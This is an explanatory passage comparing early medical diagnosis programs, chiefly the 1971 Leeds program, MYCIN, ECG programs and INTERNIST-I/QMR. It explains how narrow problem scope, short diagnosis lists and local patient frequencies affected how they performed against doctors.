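The Leeds program of 1971 had three advantages. It dealt with a narrow problem, chose among only seven diagnoses, and used frequencies from real patients in the same area.

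Narrowing the problem gives a program more data on each disease. With about 600 past patients and seven categories, the Leeds team averaged about 85 patients per category. Spread over INTERNIST-I's 500 diseases, the same 600 patients would have averaged about one per disease, too few to estimate frequencies. A narrow problem also needs fewer terms, so a team can define each one carefully and check that doctors use it consistently.

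The Leeds program lost its lead over doctors when it lost the third advantage, local frequencies. It only matched the doctors in the Leeds emergency department and did worse than those at three Scottish hospitals. The problem was still narrow and the list of answers still short, but the doctors and other conditions had changed, so these results do not isolate the effect of local frequencies.

Other programs did well without local frequencies. The two statistical ECG programs of 1991, which used records of patients with independently confirmed diagnoses, did about as well as the cardiologists. The findings they used came from electrodes rather than a doctor's choice of words, so they may have been easier to transfer to another hospital. MYCIN relied on specialists' judgment, supplemented by published cases and the records of three hospitals. It also addressed a narrow problem with few reasonable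 answers. The ten prescribers produced only about four different treatments for each meningitis case.

INTERNIST-I and QMR had none of the three advantages. Their developers also could not simply have enlarged a program that had them. In 1982, Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully adapted a program built for a limited field to more general use. Narrow programs also leave part of the diagnosis to the doctor. For example, a doctor has to recognize that a patient has meningitis before MYCIN's advice on treating it is useful.
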